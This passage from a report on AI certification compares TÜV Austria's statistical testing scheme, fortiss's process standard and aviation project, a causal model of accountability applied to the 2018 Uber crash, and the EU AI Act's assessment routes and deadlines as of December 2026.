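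They do not cite Pretschner's or Hauer's papers, although the coupon collector method is meant to answer their question of when to stop testing. Their objection to coverage criteria in general also applies to this method, because even a complete list of scenario types is not enough to tell how often the car will fail in them.

### TÜV Austria's certification scheme

The testing company TÜV Austria already uses statistical tests to certify learned systems. It began developing its scheme with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, which covered only supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in low-criticality applications. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version and does not cite Pretschner or Hauer either.

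The scheme requires a precise description of the application domain, minimum performance levels that follow from a risk analysis, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The description must also explain how to draw the samples, so that an outsider could repeat the test. In one example, a system looks for scratches on metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a random sample, the system could reach 80% accuracy while getting every red part wrong. If half the sample is red, 80% accuracy means it gets at least 60% of the red parts right. Similarly, if one pedestrian in 200 used a wheelchair, a pedestrian detector could miss every wheelchair user and still find 99.5% of pedestrians, so it would need a separate minimum for wheelchair users.

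The number of tests also matters. Suppose the required accuracy is 90% and a system gets 94 of 100 samples right. A system with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, which is too often for the result to be convincing. With 188 correct out of 200, that chance falls to 3.2% and the system passes. A few hundred samples can therefore show that a system meets a modest requirement like this one, but they are of little use for demonstrating the low failure rates that a self-driving car needs.

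Nessler and colleagues, who set out the principle behind the scheme, reject fixed test sets for certification because they fear that information about the tests would leak into training. They want fresh random samples after training has finished. Pretschner also rejects fixed test sets, but he wants a new search because he fears that old tests no longer challenge a new system. A certifier could reasonably require both, using the search to find faults and the random sample to estimate how often the system fails.

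TÜV Austria's auditors have found many mistakes that make a good score misleading. Some teams tested a product meant for all of Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, or imitated difficult conditions with image filters. Others put images from the same video into both the training and the test data. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this last mistake with a well-known system for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers first divided 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random, so images of the same patient appeared in both sets. When they later kept each patient's images together, performance fell.

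Retraining creates another difficulty because a test result applies only to the version tested. If a team retrains and tests until a version passes, and each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 inadequate versions passes is 64%. Schweighofer and colleagues propose dividing the permitted 5% among successive versions. With ten equal shares, the first version must pass at the 0.5% level, which raises the bound in the 3/n rule to about 5.3/n. If it passes, its share carries over to the next version, and if it fails, the share is lost.

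The certification scheme is not accredited, and it is not the official assessment under the EU AI Act. Schweighofer and colleagues report what the auditors found, but not how often certified systems later failed, so it is too early to say how well the certificate predicts safety. They call it an illusion that performance tests alone could establish an AI system's quality, and their auditors also examine how the developers collected data, trained the model and plan to monitor it. Auditors need some of this evidence even to interpret the test score, because they could not tell from the score alone that the same patients appeared in the training and test data.

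## Should a certificate cover the product or the process, and what does the EU AI Act require?

Pretschner favoured certifying how developers work when he spoke in Brussels in March 2021, four weeks before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether he has commented on the Act since. His preference fits his argument about specifications, because an assessor can check whether a team analysed the risks, documented its data and kept test images out of training without needing a complete definition of a pedestrian.

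A process certificate can also stay valid when the model is retrained. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its pedestrian detector errs on fewer than one image in a million. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3 million independent test images without an error. If the team retrains the detector every month and tests each version on new images, it needs 36 million images a year, whereas a certificate for the retraining procedure could stay valid throughout. acatech also points out that when each version must be certified, developers sometimes leave IT systems unimproved because renewing the certificate is too expensive. If the old version has a known fault, the product is then less safe than it would be without the certificate.

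However, a careful process can still produce a dangerous detector. Certifying the product against a minimum detection rate for wheelchair users would expose a detector that misses them, but only if someone thought to set that minimum. The experts of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German AI network based at acatech, recommend certifying either the product or a mixture of product and process. Their recommendations don't include certifying the process alone, so they lean further towards the product than Pretschner did in Brussels.

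There may also be no process evidence. Autischer (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, describes an attempt to certify a publicly available AI system with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Such systems may have no active developers and were often not built with certification in mind. An outsider can still test one, but nobody can retroactively carry out a risk analysis that its developers skipped.

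Product and process certificates can be combined for a system that is still being developed. The assessor could certify the retraining procedure on condition that every new version passes a test before release. The tests would be no cheaper, but the paperwork would not have to start again each month.

### fortiss's standard and its aviation project

fortiss's standard, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, deals mainly with the process. It has six volumes of roughly 60 pages each, and it covers the work from collecting data and training a network to analysing the result. In the fortiss interview about it, Henrik Putzer explains the reasoning by comparing three technologies. Electronic parts fail at random, so engineers estimate failure rates. Software does not wear out, so they try to avoid design errors by working systematically. Neural networks add failures that come from uncertainty, and the standard is meant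 to manage these.

In Putzer's examples, developers check whether the data cover every type of road user and all kinds of weather, and count how often the network mistakes people for bushes. They also use heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the output. In one project, heat maps showed that a network recognised pedestrians mainly by their feet, which is dangerous when people walk behind parked cars. To correct this, the developers trained it on many more images of pedestrians whose feet were hidden.

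The fortiss institute announced that the standard filled a gap, because developers could build a fully automated car but could not verify that it was safe in all driving situations. Harald Rueß said that compliance with an AI standard should be a condition for approving autonomous vehicles. But in the interview, Putzer said that researchers were still asking what a safety argument for a neural network should look like and what the minimum requirements were. Inspection bodies also still needed a way to check a finished system within a reasonable time. Rueß put image recognition at perhaps 95 to 98% accuracy, while recognising traffic signs in a safety-critical system would require significantly more than 99.9999%. Even at 98%, the error rate would be 20,000 times too high. Detectors have improved since then, but a process standard cannot measure by how much.

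Rueß's best argument is aviation's record. He credits standards from the 1970s and 1980s with making software-based flight control possible, and says that no commercial aircraft has crashed solely because of a software malfunction. The claim depends on "solely", because two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after one faulty sensor caused a flight-control function to push the nose down repeatedly. The software broadly did what its requirements prescribed, but those requirements were bad. Aviation's record is still a good reason to take process standards seriously, although it comes from software with written requirements that a reviewer could have challenged.

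fortiss also worked on KIEZ 4-0, a three-year project led by Airbus Defence and Space that aimed to make AI in aviation certifiable. As fortiss' *Flying safely with AI* (2024) describes, the researchers brought certification requirements into the early phases of development. They applied mathematical proof methods to an Airbus flight planner and verified the main algorithms that check whether a route enters a no-fly zone. The work also uncovered design errors. This is strong product evidence, but whether a route enters a no-fly zone is a question of geometry with a clear right answer. The recommendations that the project exchanged with the European aviation safety agency, EASA, were mainly about human factors and symbolic AI, meaning systems built on explicit rules. They leave the harder case of learned components largely open.

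The project's work on human factors is closer to Pretschner's concern. The researchers asked developers to decide what task the AI should have before improving its performance. In one case, an AI system can suggest another airport when bad weather or a medical emergency prevents a flight from reaching its destination. The researchers wanted pilots to stay fully involved in the decision so that they could notice a bad suggestion. If a team writes down this division of work early, an assessor can later test whether pilots notice bad suggestions, which turns a process decision into a product requirement.

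### Tracing a failure to someone responsible

A certificate could also draw on Pretschner's research on responsibility. In *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Kacianka and Pretschner object that people often demand "accountable" software without defining the word. They define a system as accountable if every outcome has a person or company responsible for it. Someone is responsible if they had committed to act in a certain way, could affect the outcome, and would have prevented it by acting as expected. A second party must also be able to demand an explanation from them and blame them on the basis of facts.

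The facts come from a structural causal model, written M = (U, V, F). V contains the variables that the model explains, such as whether the car brakes. U contains outside influences that the model does not explain. F contains a rule for each variable in V that determines its value from the other variables. Designers choose an event, identify who could answer for it, pick a definition of accountability, and check whether the model contains the causal links that the definition requires. If any are missing, they change the design.

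Kacianka and Pretschner apply this to the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road. The software repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was distracted. Volvo, which had built the chassis, argued that its own collision avoidance system would have prevented the crash, but Uber had turned it off. The paper compares three designs: the driver can always take over, the machine can override the driver, or the driver has no influence.

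Let D, S and E be true if the driver, Uber's software and Volvo's emergency brake, respectively, try to avoid the pedestrian. T is true if the car takes evasive action, and P if it hits her. A simplified version of the first design is

T = D or S or E, and P = not T.

In the crash, D, S and E were all false. The car would not have hit her if any one of them had been true, so all three are causes in the model. An investigator must still ask who had committed to do what. In the second design, the driver's action helps only if the machine does not override it, so the car has to record every override. In the third, D drops out of the equation for T, so nobody could fairly hold the driver accountable.

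The "would it have happened otherwise" test used here does not always work. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is texting at the wheel when Bob runs a red light and their cars collide. Bob would have caused an accident even if Alice had been paying attention, so by this test her texting was not a cause, although most people would say it was. Kacianka and Pretschner therefore use a more elaborate definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl.

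For certification, the method suggests that an assessor could check before sale whether the manufacturer has named someone responsible for each serious failure, and whether the car records enough for an investigator to find the cause. Neither check needs a definition of "pedestrian". The main limitation is that a car can be fully accountable in this sense and still hit people. The method also assumes an accurate causal model, which Kacianka and Pretschner admit is not easy to get. Their example treats Uber's software as a single variable, so it can show that the software's failure to react caused the crash, but not why the software misclassified the woman the car hit.

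EDAP, the bidt scheme for ethical deliberation, would contribute earlier. In a regular team discussion, someone may ask whether the detector works for people in wheelchairs while there is still time to collect more images. The minutes would be process evidence, but an assessor should give them little weight unless the discussion led to something checkable, such as new training data or a separate minimum detection rate.

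### What the AI Act requires

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement, while Annex I covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The fortiss interview mentions a network trained on 40,000 examples to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Such a system is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Three of the Act's articles are most relevant to what a certificate should cover.

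| Article | What the provider of the eye-disease system must do | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify how the system could harm patients, reduce those risks, and keep the analysis up to date while the system is in use | Mostly process, but the required tests give product evidence |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, cope with errors and attacks, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use | Product |
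| 17, quality management | Keep written procedures for design, data, testing, changes and incident reports, and set out who is responsible for what | Process |

Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act gives no numbers. The provider must propose and justify how many patients the system may miss, such as one in 20 or one in 1,000. The law thus obliges the provider to write part of the specification that Pretschner says is missing, and an assessor can then at least criticise the choice. Article 17 also requires a framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and a causal model like Kacianka and Pretschner's could help a provider draw it up.

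The Act has two assessment routes of its own. Under Annex VI (internal control), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. No outsider takes part, so this is not certification in acatech's strict sense. Under Annex VII, an outside organisation called a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and later audits the provider periodically. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also get access to the training data and, as a last resort, to the trained model. An Annex VII assessment therefore begins with documents but can also produce independent evidence about the product.

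Most uses in Annex III need only internal control. Only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may need a notified body, and their providers can still choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards. For medical devices and similar products, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and clarified that this procedure must also cover the AI requirements and the quality management system. The regulation also lets small and medium-sized firms scale their quality management to their size if they keep the rigour needed for compliance.

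The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The assessor therefore approves a plan for future versions without seeing them, which is close to certifying a process. Each version must still meet Article 15, so a cautious assessor would want the plan to include a test with a fixed pass mark.

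### Why cars and aircraft are mostly outside the Act

These duties do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. Section B of Annex I lists the EU laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships, and high-risk AI in those products is subject to only a few of the Act's articles, which do not include Articles 9, 15 and 17. The EU did not want to disturb the approval authorities and procedures that already exist for cars and aircraft.

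The Commission must instead take the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes new technical rules under those sector laws. The Omnibus extended this duty to more parts of the aviation regulation. The phrase "take into account" lets the Commission adapt the requirements. The duty does not cover Article 17, on quality management, but both sectors already have their own process rules. For example, the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated cars combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with tests of the vehicle.

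The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that reflect Article 17 as well as the technical requirements. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a factory robot that recognises people will therefore have much the same duties as under the Act, but through machinery law.

### Dates and standards as of December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on sale by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and the manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same model. A provider could therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements, much like the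 developers acatech describes.

One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything" and links it especially to Article 17. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026. Citation gives a standard its legal effect. The remaining standards were still in development in late October.

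So far, providers have an official standard for the process but none for accuracy or robustness. Those standards will be harder to write, because "appropriate" accuracy means different things for an eye scan and a hiring tool. The gap also affects whether manufacturers can assess their own products. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 alone does not cover them all.

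These standards will in practice decide much of what counts as safe enough, so it matters who writes them. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.
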